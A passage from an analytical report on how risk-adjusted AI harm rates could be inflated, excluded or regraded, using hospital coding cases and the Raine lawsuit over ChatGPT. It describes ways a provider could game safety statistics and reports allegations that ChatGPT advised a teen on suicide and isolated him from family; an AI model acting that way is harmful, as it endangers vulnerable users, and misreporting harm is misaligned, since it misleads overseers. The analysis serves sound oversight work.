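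A scorer can inflate E with the fewest changes by scoring requests after seeing the response. With two tiers the gain is small, since moving all 108 harmful cases in the ordinary tier to the high-risk tier adds only 0.11 to E. But if the scorer can assign any probability, it can add 40 expected harms by giving each of the 240 harmful cases a score of about one in six and leaving the other 999,760 requests alone. The new scores would also seem more accurate, because they would match the outcomes better.

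Hospitals have had a similar problem with complications. Shine describes risk models that treat a condition the hospital caused as an existing illness, which raises expected deaths. He also notes that including diagnoses such as cardiac arrest, which often come just before death, makes a model look better at prediction than it is. Medicare now requires hospitals to mark which conditions were present on admission, but he found that hospitals did not always comply.

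For AI, Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling each prompt separately from its response. This is harder in a long conversation, where a score for the fifth request normally takes the system's first four answers into account. A harmful answer from the system can then raise the expected harm of the next request. A score that depends on responses will also vary with how the system writes them. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes in factors such as output style could shift the share of harmful responses missed by a safety judge by as much as 24 percentage points.

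### Scores that drift without gaming

Model-assigned scores also change unintentionally. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) asked five language models to score texts for toxicity, sentiment and political leaning, and varied only the rating scale. Switching from whole numbers to decimals, changing the number of points or adding negative numbers moved about 20% of texts to a different third of the scale, and the share was 29% to 40% for toxicity. Detailed scoring rubrics did not help. The models put substantially more texts in the high-toxicity band on scales with negative numbers, apparently because they treated zero as "not toxic". A provider that replaced a scale of 0 to 10 with one of −5 to 5 could therefore enlarge its high-risk tier by accident.

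Upgrades to the scoring model can also make estimates of expected risk inaccurate. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free tool that rates text and images for harmful content, says the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration. Each score is the model's confidence that the content belongs to a category such as violence, not the chance that a response will cause harm. A provider would therefore have to convert the scores into expected risk, and an upgrade could make the old conversion wrong.

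But upgrades do not always change much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared models that grade other models' answers. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. By contrast, moving from the smallest Qwen3 model tested to the next size up raised accuracy on one test from 46.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy is only a partial guide, because two scorers that make equally many mistakes can produce very different values of E if one errs mostly towards high risk and the other towards low.

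Few classifiers produce probabilities that a provider could add up without adjusting them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers of unsafe content it tested, but their confidence estimates were less reliable. The best-calibrated model, LLaDA-Guard, had an average error of 8.75 percentage points, while an ordinary request in the running example has a risk of 0.01%. Test sets contain far more harmful material than real traffic, so this error would not carry over directly, but it shows that raw scores need a lot of recalibration before they can go into E.

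### What refitting does

An evaluator can refit the reference model by re-estimating each tier's score from newer data. Whether this removes the inflation depends on whose harms the data include.

Suppose the provider has moved its 40,000 ordinary requests into the high-risk tier, and the evaluator then runs the reference system on the enlarged tier. The reference system causes 110 harms on the original 100,000 requests and 4 on the added ones, so the tier's score falls from 110 to about 81 per 100,000. E returns to 200 and the ratio to 1.2. The provider gains nothing by lowering a tier's threshold if someone then remeasures the wider tier.

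If the evaluator refits the model on the provider's own harms, E equals O by construction. The ratio is then 1.0 whether or not the provider has inflated the expected risk, and it no longer shows the 20% excess over the reference system. A provider that refits every quarter on the previous quarter's data compares itself only with its recent past. If relabelling raises E by 5% each quarter, actual harm can rise just as fast while the ratio stays at 1.0, and after a year the system would cause about 22% more harm on the same traffic. Keeping the old scores fixed would reveal a real rise in harm as long as the labels were stable, but any relabelling would then have its full effect on the ratio, as it did in New York's long-term trend for heart surgery.

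Suppose an evaluator compares two providers, A and B, and fits one model to their pooled data. Each has the traffic in the running example and 240 harms, so each has a ratio of 1.0. A then moves 40,000 ordinary requests, with about 5 harms among them, into its high-risk tier. Refitting the model lowers the pooled score for that tier from 132 to 112 per 100,000, and the ordinary tier's score stays at 12.

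| Provider | High-risk requests | E after refitting | O | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140,000 | 260 | 240 | 0.92 |
| B | 100,000 | 220 | 240 | 1.09 |

The two systems behave identically, but B now looks 18% worse than A. If B copies A, both ratios return to 1.0 and the high-risk label becomes less informative. Shine expected a similar effect in hospitals, where an illness "will enhance risk less" if more doctors record it because it raises expected deaths. In a large pool of systems, A's relabelling would hardly affect the fitted scores, so A's ratio would approach 0.83 and its competitors' ratios would rise only slightly.

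### From hospitals to AI

The argument that AI providers will inflate recorded risk, as some hospitals did, has three premises. The organisation being judged records the risk, it gains from a lower risk-adjusted harm rate, and overstating risk is easy and hard to detect.

A language-model provider has more control over its recorded risk than a hospital does. Hospitals enter the diagnoses, but most buy their risk adjustment from companies that do not disclose exactly how much each diagnosis counts. Shine writes that doctors and coders cannot easily pick out the few illnesses that raise a patient's expected risk most. A language-model provider can write the scoring prompt, choose the model that applies it and see how each change affects E before adopting it.

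The premise about rewards is much weaker at present. Medicare tied payments to adjusted outcomes and recorded severity, but language-model providers have no comparable stake yet. A reward could still arise informally. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a team that compares versions by an AI judge's scores and keeps the best is selecting by that judge, even if the team doesn't call it that. Similarly, a team could try several scoring prompts, see the harm rate each one gives and keep one with a reassuring result, without intending to deceive anyone.

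AI providers also have reasons not to exaggerate risk. A hospital that records its patients as sicker usually earns more without looking worse, but an AI provider that reports a rise in high-risk traffic from 10% to 14% in one quarter may attract regulators and journalists. If the same label also triggers a filter, inflating it blocks legitimate users, which Anthropic's biology safeguards have also done. A provider could avoid blocking them by calculating its harm rate from a separate set of labels that users would never notice.

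Overstating risk takes less time and effort for AI providers than for hospitals. The jump in recorded heart failure in New York took two years and involved many staff, whereas an AI provider can change one sentence of a prompt and alter every score the same afternoon. Hospitals also face regulatory and financial penalties when investigators catch them overcoding, and there is no established equivalent for AI risk scores.

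An insider at an AI provider can detect overstated risk much more easily than an insider at a hospital can. Logs preserve the requests themselves, so the provider can run last year's scorer and this year's on the same million requests and compare the two values of E. It can also run the reference system on the 40,000 requests it moved, where finding 4 harms instead of the claimed 44 would show that the risk was overstated. A hospital cannot re-examine last year's patients as they were on admission or treat them a second time.

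An outsider usually has none of this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because Anthropic's classifiers refused some prompts and sent others to a weaker model. The testers could not readily tell which model had answered. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so it had a record that the testers lacked. But even a provider cannot rescore requests if it has deleted its logs, and nobody can repeat the original scores if a supplier retires the old scoring model. Abou Mrad and colleagues count any update to the underlying model as a new judge, even if the product keeps its name. They add that rescoring a fixed set of cases can reveal drift but not whether the judge is reliable on current cases.

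The hospital record is therefore good evidence that recorded risk can rise quickly when there is an incentive to raise it, but weak evidence of how often AI providers will inflate it on purpose. It is also little help in interpreting a sudden rise in E. In a hospital, many people have to change what they write before recorded risk moves much, so a large increase suggests that something has encouraged them to. But an AI provider's expected harm could jump by 20% overnight because a supplier updated a model, without anyone at the provider knowing.

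## Labelling traffic as adversarial or out of scope

A provider can also change its harm rate by labelling traffic as adversarial (the user was deliberately trying to make the system misbehave) or out of scope (the use was one the provider did not intend or does not allow). Either label may be accurate, and providers need them to study attacks and improve their defences.

The effect on the harm rate depends on what the provider does with a labelled request. The provider can give the request a higher risk score, exclude it, or refuse to serve the user. The first two change only the records, while refusal changes what happens to people, though not always for the better.

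### Forty labels instead of 40,000

The provider in the running example has 240 observed harms against 200 expected, so its O/E ratio is 1.2. Suppose that 25,000 of its 100,000 high-risk requests are adversarial, and that the reference system would cause 300 harms per 100,000 adversarial requests, or 75 in all. The reference system would cause 110 harms across the high-risk tier, so the other 35 come from the remaining 75,000 requests, at about 47 per 100,000. The provider's system causes 20% more harms than the reference system on every kind of request, with 90 on adversarial requests, 42 on the other high-risk requests and 108 on ordinary requests.

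Putting adversarial requests in their own tier is fair if the evaluator also lowers the score of the other high-risk requests from 110 to 47, which keeps E at 200. If the evaluator leaves that score at 110, the adversarial risk counts twice, E rises to 247.5 and the ratio falls to 0.97.

| What the provider does | Requests relabelled | O | E | O/E | Raw rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
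| Nothing | 0 | 240 | 200 | 1.20 | 24.0 |
| Moves ordinary requests into the high-risk tier | 40,000 | 240 | 240 | 1.00 | 24.0 |
| Raises the score of adversarial requests, leaves other scores alone | 25,000 | 240 | 247.5 | 0.97 | 24.0 |
| Excludes all adversarial requests, corrects the other scores | 25,000 | 150 | 125 | 1.20 | 15.4 |
| Excludes all adversarial requests, leaves other scores alone | 25,000 | 150 | 172.5 | 0.87 | 15.4 |
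| Excludes 40 harmful requests | 40 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

If the remaining scores are right, excluding every adversarial request does not change the O/E ratio. If they are wrong, even a consistent exclusion makes a system that is 20% worse than the reference look 13% better. Refusing to serve the people who sent those requests would produce the same figures, so an observer cannot tell from the ratio whether 90 harms never occurred on the provider's system or occurred and were not counted.

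The easiest method is to exclude only requests that ended in harm. Each exclusion removes one harm from O and at most 0.0011 from E. Forty labels added after the fact lower O to 200 and the ratio to 1.0, whereas score inflation needs 40,000 relabelled requests to reach that ratio. Exclusion also lowers the raw rate from 24 to 20 per 100,000, which rescoring cannot do, so a provider that publishes only raw rates could use it today.

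All 40 labels can be true, because 90 of the provider's harms came from adversarial requests and it needs to find only 40 of them. The distortion comes from leaving the 24,910 harmless adversarial requests in the count.

This can happen without anyone intending it. When a request ends in harm, staff investigate it and naturally ask whether the user was trying to cause trouble. Nobody asks that about the 999,760 requests that ended well, so even if each review is reasonable, almost all the adversarial users it finds will be among the harms. A group of exclusions in which every request ended in harm might look suspicious, but a provider could hide the pattern by also excluding 1,000 harmless adversarial requests. That would remove 1.1 expected harms and raise the ratio only to 1.01.

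### The pneumonia patients who left the measure

American hospitals report a risk-adjusted death rate for pneumonia patients, and for years they could influence which patients it counted. The measure covered patients whose principal diagnosis, the main reason for the stay, was pneumonia. Someone with severe pneumonia may also have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or respiratory failure, and a hospital could often justify recording either as the principal diagnosis. That made pneumonia a secondary diagnosis and removed the patient from the measure.

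Excluding patients improves an adjusted rate only if they are more likely to die than the risk model predicts. If the model were perfect, excluding them would remove as many expected deaths as actual ones, on average. The model for Medicare's pneumonia patients uses insurance claims from the hospital stay and the year before it. *An Administrative Claims Model for Profiling Hospital 30-Day Mortality Rates* gives the model a score of 0.70 for distinguishing patients who die from those who survive, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the model's defense, the paper cites the strong agreement between its hospital ratings and those from a model built on medical records, but that agreement would not reveal patients missing from both.

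Hospitals differ in how often they enter sepsis or respiratory failure as the principal diagnosis for patients with pneumonia. *Variation in Diagnostic Coding of Patients With Pneumonia* (Rothberg, Pekow and colleagues, 2014) studied adults treated at 329 hospitals between 2007 and 2010. It calculated each hospital's adjusted death rate under the usual definition of pneumonia, and again after adding patients with a principal diagnosis of sepsis or respiratory failure and a secondary diagnosis of pneumonia. Under the usual definition, 4.3% of hospitals were significantly better than average and 6.4% were significantly worse. Under the broader one, the shares were 11.9% and 22.8%, and 28.3% of hospitals changed category. Among the fifth of hospitals that used the sepsis and respiratory-failure codes most, 40.9% moved to a worse category and 7.6% to a better one. Among the fifth that used them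 least, 20.0% moved to a better category and none to a worse one.

Hospitals that used the codes freely therefore tended to look better under the usual definition than under the broader one. This does not show that they chose the codes to look better, because a sepsis diagnosis also usually brings a higher payment. A hospital with sicker patients will honestly record more sepsis, and if the model misses part of that severity, the broader definition will make the hospital look worse than it is. Some of the changes probably arose because the broader definition counts more deaths, which makes it easier to distinguish a hospital from the average. The study counted only deaths in hospital, whereas the public measure covers 30 days.

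Lindenauer, Lagu and colleagues (2012), in *Association of diagnostic coding with trends in hospitalizations and mortality*, found that coding also affected the national trend. They used a large national sample of admissions from 2003 to 2009 and adjusted death rates for age and sex.

| Principal diagnosis | Admissions per 1,000 people, 2003 | 2009 | Died in hospital, 2003 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
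| Pneumonia | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Sepsis, with pneumonia second | 0.4 | 1.1 | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Respiratory failure, with pneumonia second | 0.44 | 0.48 | 25.1% | 19.2% |
| All three groups | 6.3 | 5.6 | 8.3% | 8.8% |

The death rate fell in every group but rose in the three groups combined, because the mix of diagnoses shifted towards sepsis. Recoding can produce this pattern on its own. A patient with a 15% chance of dying is much sicker than the average pneumonia patient but less sick than the average sepsis patient. Recoding that patient from pneumonia to sepsis lowers the death rate of both groups, although the patient is no more likely to survive.

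A real increase in sepsis could also have contributed. But in Scotland, the share of admissions with pneumonia as a secondary diagnosis stayed close to 2.5% from 2000 to 2012, according to *Pneumonia hospitalisations in Scotland following the introduction of pneumococcal conjugate vaccination*. That makes a general change in the disease less likely, though the comparison is rough because Scottish records hold only six diagnoses and those in the American sample up to 15.

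The combined death rate may make care look worse than it was. Hospitals admitted fewer people overall, and if they were treating more of the mild cases at home, the patients they admitted would have been sicker. Lindenauer and colleagues also adjusted for patients' other illnesses and found that the combined death rate fell from 8.3% to 7.8%, a drop of 6.3%, compared with 28.2% for the pneumonia group alone after adjusting for age and sex. The 6.3% figure may also be too favourable, because it depends on recorded illnesses.

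In reply, Ruhnke, Perraillon and Cutler (2013), in *Mortality Reduction among Pneumonia Patients Still Substantial*, accepted that coding changes had affected the figures but argued that deaths had still fallen considerably. The two teams disagree about how much of the improvement was real. Lindenauer and colleagues' adjusted figures are consistent with real progress, but much less than the figures for the pneumonia group alone suggest.

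Exclusion did not distort every pneumonia measure. Since October 2015 Medicare's measure of pneumonia readmissions has included some patients with sepsis and some with aspiration pneumonia, which people get by inhaling food or fluid. *Changes in coding of pneumonia* (2019) applied the old and new definitions to Medicare admissions from 2008 to 2015, which gave 2.3 million admissions under the old definition and 3.6 million under the new one. Between the law that created the readmission penalties and the first penalties, readmission rates fell by 1.07 percentage points a year under the old definition and 1.28 under the new one. The fall was therefore not a result of patients leaving the measure.

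The likely explanation is that the patients who left were much more likely to die than the others, but the difference in their risk of returning to hospital was smaller. A provider therefore probably gains most from excluding adversarial requests when counting harms that attackers try to cause, such as instructions for weapons, and least when counting errors that any user might meet.

### Turning people away

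Refusing to serve risky users can prevent harm, but it can also move it to where the provider does not see it. Dranove and colleagues studied heart-surgery report cards and found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients. They also examined outcomes for all the heart attack patients in their data, including those who did not have surgery.

Relative to other states, New York and Pennsylvania came to spend more on these patients, and the patients fared worse, particularly the sicker ones. Report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but the team concluded that they left patients worse off, at least in the short run. New York's death rate among people who had bypass surgery fell over much of the same period. Both findings can be true because someone who dies after a surgeon refuses to operate does not count as a surgical death.

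Hospitals have reasons to avoid sick patients even if the risk adjustment is right on average. Dranove and colleagues point out that good and bad hospitals probably differ most in how they treat the sickest people, so a weak hospital that takes only healthier patients can get results almost as good as a strong one's. An AI provider could do the same. Suppose its system matches the reference on ordinary requests, with 90 harms observed and 90 expected, but causes 150 harms on high-risk requests when 110 are expected. Its ratio of observed to expected harms is 240 / 200 = 1.2. If the system refuses all the high-risk requests, the ratio falls to 1.0, and nobody can tell from the ratio whether the system would have handled them well.

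Hospitals also worry that one bad year will hurt their reputation more than a good year will help it, and a bad year is more likely to happen by chance when a hospital has few patients. Chance matters less for an AI provider with millions of requests. But the most serious harms are rare enough, and attract enough publicity, that a single death could damage the provider's reputation the way a bad year does a hospital's.

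Some refusals clearly protect people. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI said it suspended his account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing. But blocking one account may not be enough. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents families suing OpenAI, describes complaints alleging that a shooter opened a second ChatGPT account and continued the same conversations there.

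To learn whether refusals reduce harm overall, a researcher would have to follow everyone who asked, including the people the provider turned away. Dranove and colleagues did this with heart attack patients. A provider cannot do it from its own logs, because they don't record what people do after they leave.

### Who counts as adversarial

Whether an adversarial label is accurate depends on what the user was trying to do, but the provider sees only what the user typed.

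A company's own testing traffic is the easiest case. Testers try to make the model misbehave to find its flaws, but no member of the public receives the answers, so the tests do not belong in the count. OpenAI's measurements, for example, leave out its employees' conversations. The provider knows which accounts its testers use, so it can exclude them before it sees any outcomes. It would be gaming the rate if it excluded only the tests that produced harmful answers, or kept harmless automated tests in the count to raise the expected harm.

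An outside security researcher also fits the definition, and a provider that has registered the researcher's account in advance can exclude it in the same way. But any user, including an attacker, can claim to be a researcher. The provider then has to judge the claim, and may be tempted to believe it once the model has given a dangerous answer.

A novelist may ask in good faith how a character might poison a rival, but a would-be poisoner could type the same words. If the model writes a vague scene, it hardly matters whether the request is labelled adversarial. If it gives workable instructions, anyone could have obtained them with the same request, so a provider that later decides the novel was a pretext and excludes the request removes a real failure from its figures.

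Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. An ordinary user might copy one from a forum to get a ruder joke, without understanding how it works. A classifier that looks for known jailbreaks will give this user the same label as an expert attacker. People also tend to share the jailbreaks that work, so a system with weak defences will probably attract more of them. If the provider excludes all jailbreaks from its harm rate, it will exclude a larger share of traffic as its defences get worse, and the rate may stay flat.

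The hardest case is a distressed person who rephrases a request after a refusal. For example, someone asks about a way to hurt themselves, the system declines and suggests a crisis line, and the person then says the question is for a story. The definition applies because the person is deliberately trying to get around a safeguard. But the safeguard exists to protect that person, and persistence after a refusal may be a sign of greater danger. A provider that excluded such conversations would leave the users most at risk out of its self-harm figures, much as the pneumonia measure left out its sickest patients.

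Excluding traffic labelled adversarial or out of scope is defensible only if no member of the public could have been harmed and the provider can identify the traffic without looking at the outcome. In all other cases, an accurate label is a reason to correct the risk score, but the provider should still count the harm.

### The misuse defence in the Raine case

A dispute of this kind is now before a court. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In a November 2025 filing, the company's lawyers argued that if his death could be attributed to any cause, the causes included his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Tangermann quotes the passage in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, along with the company's statement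 that Raine had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, long before he used the chatbot.

The defence combines an adversarial argument with an out-of-scope one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the lawyers said that ChatGPT had pointed Raine to support more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that they also relied on the user agreement, which requires teenagers to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and bars all users from discussing suicide or self-harm with it. They also invoked Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for content that others post.

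Adam's family maintains that ChatGPT worked as OpenAI had designed it. Their lawsuit blames his death on "deliberate design choices" OpenAI made when it released GPT-4o, IBTimes UK reports. The suit alleges that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from his loved ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), and that it advised him on how to kill himself, according to Arshad's *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI twice changed its rules for the model's behaviour so that it had to engage in discussions of self-harm. He also says ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his parents and offered to write a suicide note. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes his reply that Adam had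 engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI's lawyers made this argument as a legal defence, to dispute who was responsible for a death, and the company's published measurements do include a rate for harmful self-harm content. But if a provider applied the same reasoning to its harm statistics and treated any use that broke its terms as out of scope, it would exclude every conversation about self-harm and report a self-harm rate of zero, whatever the model wrote.

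The 100 referrals to support could also distort a harm rate. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI count harms per response, so each referral would count as a safe response, and a conversation that ended in a death could contain more than 100 safe responses.

A risk-adjusted rate can count a harm without settling who was at fault. A hospital counts the death of a patient who ignored medical advice, and adjusts for the patient's condition through expected deaths. A user's determination to get around safeguards could likewise raise an AI system's expected harm, as long as the reference system faced equally determined users. European Union law separately addresses whether the provider should have anticipated such behaviour, using the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

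Outsiders have struggled to judge which account of the conversations is right. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint included only selected parts of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive. It added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate the Raines' lawsuit with 11 others over ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the request and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was appointed. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, MLex reports in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product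 liability cases* (2026).

By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability, while the families argue that its design choices are product defects. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could reach 50 or more, and Swift expected the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

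## Reclassifying harms after they occur

Harm reclassification means moving an outcome to a milder category or to one that the harm rate does not count. The request still adds to expected harm (E), unlike an excluded request, but its outcome no longer adds to observed harm (O).

A provider can reclassify harms after they occur by raising the severity threshold, so that "moderate" harms stop counting and only "serious" ones remain. It can also keep the threshold but rewrite the grader's prompt, for example to ask whether a response gives "specific, actionable" instructions instead of whether it is harmful. It can move an outcome from a counted category, such as self-harm, to an uncounted one, such as poor tone. Or it can merge several harms into one incident, so that five dangerous answers to one user in an evening count once.

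A provider can also accept that harm occurred but attribute it to something other than its system. It might blame the user's earlier condition, as OpenAI's lawyers did when they pointed to Adam Raine's history of suicidal thoughts. It might also blame text already in the prompt. If a user pastes in a threatening letter and asks the model to correct the grammar, the corrected letter is still threatening. A rubric could score the whole response or only what the model added.

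Reclassifying a harm can be correct, for example when the rubric was too strict or when the model only changed the punctuation in a threatening letter that someone else had written.

### Regrading 40 of 240 harms

In the running example, the provider's system caused 240 harms against an expected 200, so the O/E ratio is 1.2. Suppose the provider raises its severity threshold and 40 of the 240 harms now fall below it. O drops to 200, but E stays at 200 because the risk scores come from the reference system's harms under the old definition. The ratio therefore falls to 1.0.

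A fair comparison also applies the new threshold to the reference data. If a sixth of the reference system's harms were equally mild, E also falls by a sixth, to about 167, and the ratio returns to 1.2.

| Grading | O | E | O/E | Reference rate per 100,000 | Adjusted rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold throughout | 240 | 200 | 1.2 | 20 | 24 |
| New threshold for the provider only | 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
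| New threshold throughout | 200 | 167 | 1.2 | 16.7 | 20 |

The adjusted rate falls from 24 to 20 whether or not anyone regrades the reference data, because it is the ratio multiplied by the reference rate, and regrading the reference data lowers the reference rate. Readers need to see the ratio as well to tell whether the reference data was regraded.

Regrading restores the ratio to exactly 1.2 only if mild harms make up the same share of both systems' harms. If only 20 of the reference system's 200 harms fell below the new threshold, E would be 180 and the ratio would be 1.11. The lower ratio would reflect a real difference, since the provider's extra harms would be milder than average.

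Merging harms has the same effect, and its size depends on which harms count as repeats. Fox and colleagues, who audited AI tools that write medical notes, confirmed 618 errors, but several of their searches could find the same error. When a model grouped errors that a single correction would fix, about 265 remained. Grouping errors with similar descriptions left 352 to 529. Merging could therefore divide the count by 1.2 to 2.3. If E still counted every harm separately, dividing O by 1.2 in the running example would lower O to 200 and the ratio to 1.0. Dividing O by 2.3 would lower it to about 104 and the ratio to 0.52.

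### Infections recorded as present on admission

In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals to treat certain infections that patients caught there, including bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein) and urinary infections from catheters. It still paid for infections that patients already had on arrival. Hospitals classified the infections themselves, and could usually mark one as present on admission if staff had found it within 48 hours. Medicare also published risk-adjusted infection rates for each hospital, and from October 2014 it penalised hospitals with high rates. A hospital that marked an infection caught there as present on admission was paid for the treatment and looked safer.

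In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati tried to estimate how often hospitals misreported infections acquired in their care as present on admission. A review of patients' charts at the University of Michigan had found 18 of 80 urinary infections wrongly marked this way, while a federal review of a few hundred records across the country had found very little misreporting. Claims data cover many more patients but do not show whether an infection was really present on admission. A hospital that reports few hospital-acquired infections and many present on admission may be misreporting, but it may also be good at preventing infections and detecting them early.

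The team used differences between state laws to distinguish between these explanations. By January 2008, 26 states had their own systems for reporting harm to hospital patients, but many required little detail. The team classed eight states as strongly regulated because they required at least two of three things: the patient's record or billing number, a detailed description of the event, and its identified cause. Those requirements made false reports easier to detect.

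Hospitals in the eight states had lower death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and did better on most measures of care. They also did better on tasks with a time limit, which suggests that they would find infections sooner. They should therefore have reported more infections as present on admission and fewer as acquired in hospital. But in a sample of about 920,000 Medicare stays from 2009 and 2010, they reported 664 infections per 100,000 stays as present on admission, against 847 in other states, and 86 as acquired in hospital, against 78. Sicker patients in the other states could explain the higher number of infections present on admission there, but sicker patients should also catch more infections in hospital, and hospitals in those states reported fewer.

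After adjusting for patients' age, illnesses, earlier infections and neighbourhoods, the team found that hospitals in the strongly regulated states recorded 121 fewer infections per 100,000 stays as present on admission, and 52 more as hospital-acquired. The figure of 52 is less certain because the raw gap was only 8. The gap grew after the team allowed for the possibility that some states had passed strict rules because their hospitals had many infections. They did this by predicting the strictness of each state's rules from indices of its taxes, government spending and labour regulation. The method works only if those indices have no other connection with how hospitals report infections. The team's statistical test did not contradict this assumption, but it cannot prove it.

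Concluding that hospitals in the less regulated states misreported more requires assuming that hospitals in the strict states caused no more infections among similar patients and were at least as accurate in recording infections that patients already had on arrival. Estimating the amount of misreporting also requires assuming that patients with the same recorded characteristics were equally prone to infection in both groups of states. Under these assumptions, Bastani and colleagues estimated that hospitals in the less regulated states wrongly marked 10,817 infections a year as present on admission, or 18.5% of the 58,520 they reported. The estimate is too low if hospitals in the strict states also misreported, since the team assumed they never did, and too high if patients in the other states were more vulnerable in ways that claims do not record.

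The estimated cost to Medicare is about $200 million a year, which is much less certain than the count. About $173 million of it comes from an estimated 1,561 bloodstream infections (95% confidence interval 99 to 3,023).

None of this shows that hospitals lied. Staff at one hospital told the researchers that doctors' notes, which coders use to prepare claims, are often sparse. Some doctors give antibiotics without ordering the test that would confirm an infection. Billing software often fills in the higher-paying diagnosis, and a coder can leave it there. Coders are supposed to record unclear cases as hospital-acquired, but administrators may press them to do otherwise. An AI provider could introduce a similar bias by telling its grader to treat a harm as pre-existing whenever the evidence is unclear.

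### How accurate the records were

The same present-on-admission flags also help adjust death rates for risk, by separating illnesses that patients arrived with from complications that the hospital may have caused. *The accuracy of present-on-admission reporting in administrative data* (Goldman, Chu and colleagues, 2011) checked the flags on secondary diagnoses in 1,059 medical records from 48 California hospitals. It found that the flags were moderately accurate and that accuracy differed between hospitals. It recommended improving the flags before using them in assessments tied to payment.

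Hospitals now complete present-on-admission flags consistently. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* (Triche, Xin and colleagues, 2021) examined admissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia from 2015 to 2018. More than 99% of hospitals included the flags on more than 80% of claims, excluding small critical access hospitals, which do not have to report them. The study did not check whether the flags were correct, but it cites a 2011 study in which they agreed with medical records 74.3% of the time and a 2009 study, using an Australian version of the codes, that found 93.4% agreement.

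Errors of this size may matter little for some purposes. *Effect of Present-on-Admission (POA) Reporting Accuracy on Hospital Performance Assessments* compared rankings of 268 California hospitals by heart attack deaths, with and without the flags in the risk model. Adding the flags moved 67 hospitals (25%) by at least 10% in the ranking. The researchers then simulated errors in the flags for six serious risk factors. Over-reporting contributed to a change in rank for 4% of hospitals, and under-reporting for fewer than 1%.

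But the study's data came from 2005, before Medicare's payment rule gave hospitals a reason to misreport present-on-admission flags. In the study, the flags also changed only patients' expected risk. Wrongly marking an infection as present on admission removes one harm from the observed count (O), and it also raises the expected count (E) if the risk model uses the flag.

Ignoring the flags for illnesses present on admission would be worse, because a hospital would then get credit for complications it caused, an error Shine also warned about. *Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards Based on Administrative Data* compared models that used only illnesses present on admission with models that used every recorded diagnosis, including complications. The second kind of model missed 33% of the hospitals that the first kind identified as poor performers for heart attacks, and 40% of those it identified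 for bypass surgery.

### A new definition against an old baseline

The regrading problem in the running example occurred in American hospitals in 2015. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a standardised infection ratio, which is an O/E ratio for infections. That year it narrowed its definition of a catheter-associated urinary infection to exclude cases with low levels of bacteria and cases with only yeast, because yeast in urine usually does not mean infection.

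CDC's *2015 SIRs Using Historical Baselines* reports that the national ratio of observed infections to the number expected from 2009 data fell from 1.000 in 2014 to 0.569 in 2015, a drop of 43%. When CDC also removed the yeast cases from the 2014 figures, the drop was only 17.1%. Even that probably overstates the improvement, since the 2014 figures still included infections with low levels of bacteria.

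Some of the infections were then counted as central-line infections. Staff do not count a bloodstream infection against a central line if they can trace it to another source. Before 2015, they could trace a yeast infection in the blood to one in the urinary tract, but the new definition no longer counted yeast as a cause of urinary tract infection. The national ratio for central-line infections rose by 21.8% in 2015, partly for this reason and partly because CDC tightened its rules for tracing infections to other sources. *Definitional Change in NHSN CAUTI Was Associated with an Increase in CLABSI* (Fakih, Groves and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in 137 intensive care units. The urinary ratio fell by 44.2%, the central-line ratio rose by 30.6%, and the rate of central-line infections involving the yeast Candida rose by 91.1%.

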